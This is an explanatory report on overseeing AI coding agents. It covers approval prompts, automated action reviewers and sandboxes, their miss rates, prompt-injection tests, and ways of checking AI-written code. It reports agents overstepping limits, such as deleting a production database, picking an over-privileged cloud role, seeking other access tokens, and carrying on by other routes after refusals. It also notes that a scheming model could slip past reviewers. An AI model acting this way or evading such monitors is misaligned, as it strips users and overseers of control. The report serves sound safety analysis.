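Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. That pattern fits approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Regular breaks or shorter sessions would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

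### How far the result carries

The testers had no stake in the code. A command that wipes a disk in a borrowed test environment destroys nothing of value, and some testers may have assumed, correctly, that the people running the study wouldn't let anything bad happen. Developers working on their own company's database have more reason to read each command before approving it, so the 13.6% may well understate what they would catch, although nobody has run the same trial on real projects.

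The trial also tested only one kind of prompt, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. In practice, harmful actions often arise from the task itself. For example, an agent asked to tidy up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code) may delete some that colleagues still need. People might do worse with such cases because the deletion looks like part of the job, or better because they know which branches matter. The results also cover only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how often harmless actions were blocked by mistake.

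Anthropic sells auto mode, the alternative to human approval, and published the trial to explain why it was making auto mode the default. That is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the experiment, though a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small design choices to explain. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests to click "OK" won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic compares the reviewer with a typical user. In its earlier account of auto mode, it concedes that the switch is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully checks every action manually.

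People did much better in an experiment with fewer and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in everyday language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

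These participants had no real stake either, so that alone probably doesn't explain the 13.6% in Anthropic's trial. Their prompts differed in other ways that should matter. There were only 18, they described consequences instead of commands, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Still, the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Some of Yan's unrequested actions were mild, and 88% of the participants who approved each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% let it delete the timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages.

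### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which earlier reported 93%. Neither number by itself shows carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do read and push back on the direction of the work. The gap between the rejection rates for plans and actions still overstates the difference in attention, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger. They may prefer another design or want one more feature, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to get it changed, but hardly anybody has a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

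Users' settings are stronger evidence of weak oversight. Users can tell Claude Code to stop asking about certain kinds of command, and as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its terminal version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other commands. A user who adds that rule to get through an afternoon of testing has in effect stopped approving actions, possibly without realising it. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, and the 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still see.

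Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more favourable reading of the same habit. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with about 5% for beginners with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

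That would be a sensible way to supervise, and it matches how people manage a competent colleague, but the evidence for it is indirect. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask about everything, so everyone started with frequent approvals and could only reduce them. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users seem to interrupt mostly to steer the agent. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the main reasons listed.

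The study also covers other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people do it less on the tasks that are hardest to follow. Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company stands to benefit from that advice, but its own data on prompts support it.

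### Careful with the code, quick with the actions

Wu and colleagues asked developers about both code review and action approval, to test whether people who approve prompts without close review are careless in general. They listed seven types of action, including running destructive commands, changing production settings and reading files that hold passwords or other secrets, and asked how often each developer approved them without close review. 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

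Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance, so careful code reviewers don't seem to be more careful than others when approving the agent's actions. However, the 61% would count a developer who approves internet searches without close review but studies every deletion, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk request can be reasonable.

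Approving without close review is harder to defend when developers have reason to be cautious. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents were more likely to approve this way (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Their workplaces might have stronger technical barriers that make quick approval less dangerous, but the survey offers no evidence that this explains the difference.

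How much freedom an agent gets depends much more on the developer using it than on the task. The developers rated the autonomy they gave agents, from close supervision to independent work, for 11 activities. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. The other 70% includes random noise and differences in how individual developers treat particular activities, so the 2.1% figure doesn't show that developers ignore the task. More of them gave agents high autonomy in testing (53%) than in security and compliance work (39%). But if an employer leaves permissions to individual choice, oversight will depend more on each developer's temperament than on the risk of the work.

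The developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most could not easily find an action later if they had approved it too quickly.

The survey by Salerno and colleagues relies on self-reports from a sample that isn't representative. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are. Of those kept, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command more than 86% of the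 time. The testers were different people from the survey respondents and in a different situation, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### The best case for keeping approvals

The evidence is strongest against asking people to approve a long stream of technical commands. Defenders of human approval can fairly reply that people would make better decisions if they were asked in a better way.

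The best experimental evidence on approvals concerns when users should check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied agents that carry out long tasks and show the user only the final result. The user then has to notice any error, trace it to the step where it began, correct that step and have the agent redo the work from there. If an agent goes wrong at step 4 of 30, a user who checks only at the end must have it redo 27 steps, while one who checks after step 10 must have it redo seven. Because each check takes time, the researchers built a model that places checks where they should save more time than they take. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The study measured time and preference, so it doesn't show that well-timed checks stop more of an agent's dangerous actions.

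Plans are a good place for such a check. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with them, and a plan is usually short and in ordinary language. Reviewing a plan is also well suited to correcting the mistakes that users most want to correct. The developers in Wu's survey mainly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Fewer intervened because it was about to run a risky command (34%). But a plan can't cover what the agent improvises later. The PocketOS deletion, for example, would probably not have appeared in a plan approved beforehand.

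To judge an action, people need to see what it will change. For code, programmers already have this in a diff, which shows the old and new lines together. In Wu's survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff also gives them something concrete to judge. Actions on outside systems usually have no equivalent. Wu and colleagues propose previews that list the files or services an action will affect, and Salerno and colleagues would add whether the user can undo it. Neither group has tested whether such previews lead to better decisions.

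The remaining proposal is for agents to ask for approval less often. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample from other companies' agents appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would rarely interrupt the user, and dangerous actions would make up a larger share of its requests. Research on rare targets suggests that people would then catch more of the dangerous ones. Irreversibility alone is too narrow a test, because reading a file of passwords can do harm without changing anything, but a somewhat wider list of actions that need approval would still be short.

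Yan's experiment gives reason to be cautious about showing people fewer prompts. In a second group, an AI model cleared eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the request. Most of the prompts these participants saw should have been refused, but they approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Perhaps they assumed that the model had already filtered out anything bad. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Choosing "ask" can be less cautious than it looks, because it postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be less inclined to refuse. Participants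 in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

A refusal may also achieve less than the user thinks. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests while an agent was debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. Users often want an agent to try another way, but "you may not delete this folder" is a different instruction from "leave that data alone", and a yes-or-no button doesn't let them specify which they mean. They can specify this with a "never" rule, if the tool enforces it for every way of reaching the same result.

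For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. That is reasonable advice for an engineer who understands the system and has only a few such changes to review. The clinic manager can't judge a shell command, even with unlimited time, but could judge a request explaining that publishing this page would let anyone with a booking number read a patient's reason for visiting. The agent or some other check would have to detect the flaw before it could write that request.

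## Can an automated check replace the person's approval?

Anthropic's Auto mode uses an automated reviewer that blocked far more dangerous commands than the company's testers did. It launched in March 2026, at first only on Team plans and with an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, the following month. Both companies had seen users tire of approval prompts and turn off every check, so for many people the alternative to an automated reviewer is no review.

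OpenAI's automated reviewer checks only actions that would go outside a sandbox, while Anthropic's checks most commands directly and doesn't depend on a sandbox.

### Auto-review: a sandbox with a reviewer at its edge

In a sandbox for sorting photographs, the user might let the agent change files in the pictures folder but block internet access so that it can't upload anything. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Codex can by default change files in the project folder and read most other files on the computer, but it can't use the internet. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model outputs.

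Each of Codex's defaults is a compromise. Programming tools need files from all over the machine, so Codex can read widely, which may include a file of passwords. The internet block stops it from sending those passwords anywhere, but also from downloading a package it needs. Users without a sandbox have worse options. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, before OpenAI built one for Windows, users there had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read a file, or give the agent full access.

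If the clinic manager used Codex, the agent could write the booking pages without asking anyone, but it would have to request permission to use the internet to install the calendar package. That request normally goes to the user. If the user has turned on the automated reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead. The second agent receives the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action proposed, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It weighs the likely harm against how clearly the user asked for the action, so it may approve a risky step that the user explicitly requested. OpenAI designed it to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, and deleting things when there is a significant risk of permanent damage.

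When the reviewer refuses an action, the first agent gets the reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. It must find a safer way or stop and ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

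### Auto mode: a classifier for commands

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic. Reading and searching need no review, and neither do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action. A user's narrow permissions, such as one for a code formatter, still apply, but auto mode sets aside rules that allow any Python program. Many users had written such rules to avoid approval prompts.

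The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, the model reviews the same information again, this time with reasoning, and may allow the action. At launch, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of real cases. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

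The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for its own actions. It removed the results because attackers can hide instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). A separate program scans the results for such instructions and warns the agent. OpenAI gives its reviewer both the explanations and the results. Without them, Anthropic's classifier lacks some context. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

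More than twenty default rules block actions such as mass deletion of stored data, switching off logs, and skipping safety checks on shared systems. Whatever the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch. In August 2026, Anthropic described a stricter category of "hard denies", which the classifier should refuse even when the user asks. These include sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, as in a scripted run, it stops.

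Either check might have saved PocketOS's database, though either could also have missed the deletion. Neither applied, because PocketOS's agent ran in Cursor. Anthropic's examples of behaviour to block include an agent that hits a login error and starts looking for other access tokens. Codex's default sandbox would probably have let PocketOS's agent read the token, but not send the deletion request without review.

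### Who has a reviewer by default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In late October, it scheduled the same change for most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By early December, auto mode was the default on every plan in recent versions for the terminal and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Administrators can set another default or turn auto mode off. A downloaded project can't turn it on through its own settings files, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

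A Codex user or employer still has to turn on auto-review, as OpenAI (2026) did for its own staff. By default, therefore, Claude Code uses an AI reviewer, while Codex uses a sandbox with human approval. Other tools may provide less protection by default. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 coding agents and found that about half of the protections they could confirm were off until the user enabled them.

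### What gets through

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox let 9,280 of them run without review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Automated review therefore reduced the number of interruptions from 720 to three.

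The snapshot doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were safe or whether the seven denials were necessary. When OpenAI ran the reviewer on requests that its staff had already approved, the reviewer denied 0.9% of them. The denial rate in the snapshot was similar (seven out of 720, or about 1%), so a person might have allowed all seven denied actions, though people also allow things they shouldn't.

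To find out what the reviewer misses, OpenAI needed dangerous actions, and its real traffic contained too few. It therefore made up cases of "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised, for example by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. The reviewer denied 90.3% of them. The number of dangerous actions that get through is then:

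```
missed = actions reviewed × share that are dangerous × (1 − 0.903)
```

OpenAI didn't publish the share of real requests that are dangerous, so we have to assume it. Suppose a large company's agents take 10 million actions a month, and 720,000 of them reach the reviewer, as in the snapshot.

| Assumed share of reviewed actions that are dangerous | Dangerous actions a month | Blocked | Let through |
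|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,200 | 6,502 | 698 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 720 | 650 | 70 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72 | 65 | 7 |

The top row is probably too pessimistic for work like OpenAI's, because it implies that the reviewer would deny nearly 2% of requests instead of 1%. Even in the bottom row, seven dangerous actions get through each month. Most might do little damage, but one could delete a customer database. If a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through passes 50% by the seventh attempt. That detection rate may therefore be quite good for a person whose agent seldom tries anything dangerous, but poor for a company whose agents do so every week.

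In the middle row, a 0.9% false alarm rate would also produce about 6,500 wrong denials a month alongside the 650 correct ones, so ten of every eleven denials would be mistakes. The agent can often work around wrong denials, but the people who receive the remaining cases would again see mostly harmless requests.

The calculation leaves out the 9,280 actions that no reviewer looked at. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can do harm without leaving the sandbox, for example by altering a tool in the project folder that the user's editor later runs with full access. The 90.3% also comes from invented cases, and detection varied with the kind of danger. The reviewer denied 99.3% of prompt injection cases in three main categories, but 90.2% once OpenAI added others such as destructive deletions. OpenAI considered most of the extra misses too minor to need blocking.

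### Auto mode on real and planted dangers

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real overeager actions in its employees' sessions, each of which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The classifier allowed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The set also excludes dangers that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Judging whether a user has given permission is harder than spotting an obviously destructive command, which may be why the classifier did better in the trial with 1,053 testers.

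Anthropic also looked for harm in customers' sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

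These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which could change the conclusion. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions, six of them harmful, and 400 auto mode sessions, ten of them harmful. The rates would be 6% and 2.5%, but auto mode would have had more harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode. Users also chose their mode, and some return to manual approval when they work on production systems, where serious harm is easier to do. The comparison reasonably suggests that auto mode isn't making things much worse in practice, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the lower figure.

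Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was one of two outside organisations that tested auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier in response. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks matters more than the 7% figure, because Apollo designed its attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would attempt unprompted.

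Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in July 2026, with 72 scenarios run ten times each.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with all checks bypassed (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The second row shows that Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without any reviewer. The test could therefore hardly measure what auto mode adds, though Anthropic presents the result as a success for auto mode. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on OpenAI's model by about two-thirds. Anthropic paid for the comparison, the test left out both companies' own browser safeguards, and OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time the results came out.

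Independent evidence is scarcer, and it concerns simpler controls. Zhu and colleagues ran 2,500 trials on six coding agents, all using the AI model GLM-5.2. They planted misleading text and malicious files around ordinary programming tasks. Switching on settings that skip approval requests raised the attackers' success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%. This supports the companies' premise that running an agent with no checks is dangerous, at least with that model, but it doesn't show how well either company's reviewer works.

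### Judgement without guarantees

Both reviewers are AI models, and a model can be wrong about any particular action. Willison (2026) argues in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that a sandbox offers "a protection that doesn't depend on any model's judgment". Willison thinks both companies' reviewers appear to work well, but worries about cheaper models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. The sandboxes Willison helped to build can keep passwords outside the sandbox. A separate program adds the password to each permitted request, so the agent never holds a password it could use for something else.

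Firm limits can also block useful work, however. When Zhu and colleagues cut off the network, attack success fell from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the agents' success at their proper tasks fell by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only mode lowered task success by 34 points. Lists of forbidden commands reduced attacks, and the agents completed slightly more of their work. A reviewer is therefore best used where a fixed rule would block too much useful work. Fixed rules should block actions that nobody on the project should ever take, so that no model has to judge them.

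An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the agent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had each of ten AI models review 2,180 pieces of AI-written code, half of them wrong. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones, and the strict models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. OpenAI found that when it reduced its code reviewer's reasoning time, performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Both results concern code, and recognising that a command would delete a database is easier than finding a wrong assumption in a program. They are still a reason not to treat a second model as an independent check, especially when it comes from the same company as the agent.

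OpenAI adds that its reviewer doesn't protect against scheming, where a model deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or stay inside the sandbox, where no reviewer checks its actions. OpenAI's testers got the reviewer to approve requests it should have rejected, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. Anthropic warns that auto mode isn't a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

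### A sound action and an unwise request

Both reviewers mainly check whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. This works well when an agent exceeds its instructions. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with complete control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

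The same check offers less protection when the request itself is the problem. In one test by *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call that the user's own message had asked for. Hard denies limit this for the worst categories, but otherwise the reviewer doesn't stop users from making poor decisions. That is mostly right, since few people would want a tool that objected to every instruction. But it means the reviewer can't replace a person who would have asked whether the task was a good idea.

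The personnel officer's ranking tool could pass every such check and still be unfair to applicants. The reviewer is even less likely to catch the clinic's leaky booking page, because neither design reviews ordinary edits inside the project folder. Somebody has to check the finished code separately.

### Less watching

Users may become even less vigilant once a machine does the checking. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., presumably while asleep and unable to interrupt it.

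The link that Wu and colleagues found between more autonomy and less review held for every type of action when developers gave agents more freedom in planning, design or security work, but not in documentation or research. Yan's participants were no stricter when an AI model had filtered their prompts first.

Anthropic can fairly reply that automating approvals loses little vigilance, because the testers refused so few dangerous commands. But people who watched their agents also corrected misunderstandings and supplied missing facts, and a reviewer of dangerous actions does neither. A misunderstanding at 10 p.m. can lead to seven hours of useless work even if the agent never runs a dangerous command.

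### Who sets the rules now

An automated reviewer shifts the decision about what is too risky from each user, who may have made it carelessly, to the toolmaker, at least for everyone who keeps the defaults. Anthropic's engineers, for example, could have used only the cautious first stage of their two-stage classifier. They chose to use both stages, which miss more of the dangerous actions but give users fewer false alarms. That may well be the right balance for most people, but most users will never know that anyone made the choice. Companies that sell coding agents also have a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, although they have a strong interest in avoiding a publicised disaster.

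Users and employers can regain some of this control. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's code and policy. A company can replace part of the policy, and individuals can write their own if their employer hasn't set one. Anthropic lets users change which systems count as trusted, what to block and what to exempt, but not the instructions for interpreting an action or a user's permission. It hasn't released auto mode's source code, as *Ajar* points out, so outsiders can study it only by testing actions and recording the verdicts.

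Large organisations have staff who can adjust such rules. OpenAI's administrators set limits that employees can't override, and log what the employees' agents requested and who or what approved it. The clinic manager won't write a reviewer policy, and will in practice get the one the toolmaker considered sensible for the average user. That is probably still better than an approval prompt for somebody who can't read a shell command.

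### What the person still does

The developers in Vorwerck's article don't leave every decision to the classifier. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, so the classifier never evaluates them. Two of the users still approve messages to other people themselves. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each action manually, because "you're still responsible for what happens".

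*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a permanent "approval floor", a class of irreversible or wide-reaching actions that always need a person's authorisation, however good the agent's record. It also proposes restricting the agent's access so that one mistaken approval can't authorise more than the action under review, because the people handling these exceptions will sometimes be wrong too. Setting limits like these takes little time and doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

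The person is also the only one who knows what the software is for. Both reviewers judge the agent against the user's request, so a vague request leaves them little to judge it against. The clinic manager can specify that no patient may see another patient's booking, keep real patient data away from the agent while it builds the site, and decide when the site is ready for the public. The manager can do all this without reading code, but will still need a way to check whether the finished site keeps bookings private.

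## How can people check software they cannot read?

The clinic manager can't read the booking site's code. Professional programmers could, but coding agents now write code faster than anybody can read it. The manager and the programmers therefore both have to judge at least part of a program by other evidence, such as how it behaves when someone tries it. Programmers still have an advantage, because they can pick out the riskiest parts to read and tell whether the other evidence is reliable.

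### More code than anyone can read

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build software engineering (SE) agents and a survey of another 80. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines of code to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, a week's changes used to take about an hour to read and now take 25 to 50. Another interviewee described a backlog of pull requests, which colleagues were producing faster than they reviewed them. At a third interviewee's organisation, AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, which would take more than 230 full-time reviewers to read at the same rate. Most of the interviewees work at large technology companies and build these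 tools themselves, so other workplaces may not have reached this point.

People also understand a program less well when they don't write it themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did worse on questions about their own code. When shown two snippets that did the same thing, they picked out their own 59% of the time, compared with 96% for the chatbot users. They correctly identified a snippet's purpose 63% of the time, compared with 86%. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, the agent users did little better than the chatbot users, although they started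 from more complete code.

The two groups were about equally good at predicting how a change to the code would affect the game (74% and 75%). This is somewhat reassuring, because oversight depends more on knowing what a program will do than on recognising its text. But Balepur and colleagues suspect that these questions were too easy. The task was also small, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model.

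Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team knowingly accepts before anyone can explain it or change it safely. One interviewee compared it to a landmine that might go off later. In the survey, 54% of respondents thought it effective to hand maintenance of such code back to an AI, and 67% favoured keeping good specifications and tests so that an agent can regenerate the software when necessary. Both practices were among the lowest rated in the survey, so respondents don't seem confident that they have solved the problem.

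### How Jarred Sumner checked Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate it from Zig into Rust. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in doing so had caused frequent crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many of those mistakes. The original code was 535,496 lines long, excluding comments (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). One engineer supervised the translation, which took 11 days.

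At 400 lines an hour, reading that much code would take about 1,340 hours, or more than 33 working weeks. The full review would take longer, because the finished change added just over a million lines and the reviewer of a translation also has to compare it with the original. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and a reviewer would need more than three hours to read each minute's output.

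Sumner read a lot of the code side by side with the original, but relied mainly on other checks. Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, which became a written guide, and then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. They once caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

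The strongest check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in a language that doesn't depend on Zig or Rust, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old program and the new one. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none skipped or deleted, and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

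The translation introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that used to work and then broke, and the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 old bugs. One regression came from a line that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. In Zig it always ran, but Rust removed it from the version users receive, so a feature failed for them while still working in the developers' test version. A person reading the two lines side by side might well have missed the difference.

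Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. "Known" regressions are only those that somebody has noticed. The conditions for the rewrite were also unusually good. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. At list prices, the AI use cost about $165,000. A translation is also easier to check than a new program because the old program shows the right behaviour. The clinic's booking site has no predecessor, so somebody has to decide what counts as correct.

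### A healthcare platform built without reading the code

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied an operator in nearly the same position as the clinic manager. The operator, who had no formal software training, used coding agents to build a platform for an American healthcare practice, covering scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. The researchers interviewed the operator twice and compared the answers with six months of project records.

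The operator described what each feature should do, then approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent wrote the code and ran the tests, and a separately started agent reviewed the result. The operator then tried the feature in a private staging copy before deciding whether to release it. For difficult decisions, the operator asked AI models from several companies the same question and compared their answers.

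The agents did nearly all the writing and technical review, but the operator decided what entered production and which lessons went into a permanent rulebook. The agents read this rulebook at the start of every session, so one bad rule could affect all later work. The agents also had no access to production data. The operator therefore exercised control mainly where an agent's work would last or affect real operations, and supervised much less of how the agent did that work.

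The operator needed to know what each check had examined and what its result could prove, but didn't need to follow every line of code. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four established sets of security guidance that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks addressed 69 of the 84 relevant items (82%). That is respectable for someone without training, but it shows only that a check existed for each of those items, not that the platform was secure. The study also covers a single case, in which the operator helped create both the platform and the system for overseeing it, and can't show whether this way of working led to fewer faults.

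### Specifications and tests

A specification describes what software must do and must never do. The clinic manager could write a useful one in three sentences: patients can open only their own bookings, staff can open all of them, and nobody else can open any. That would give the agent the kind of rule that usually went unstated for the 200 published apps in the audit.

A specification can't cover what its author doesn't think of, such as whether the confirmation email should include the reason for the visit. Experienced teams have the same problem. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that much of what an agent needs to know about a project exists only in coworkers' heads. Some teams have their agents stop and ask when such knowledge is missing, and 84% of survey respondents rated this effective.

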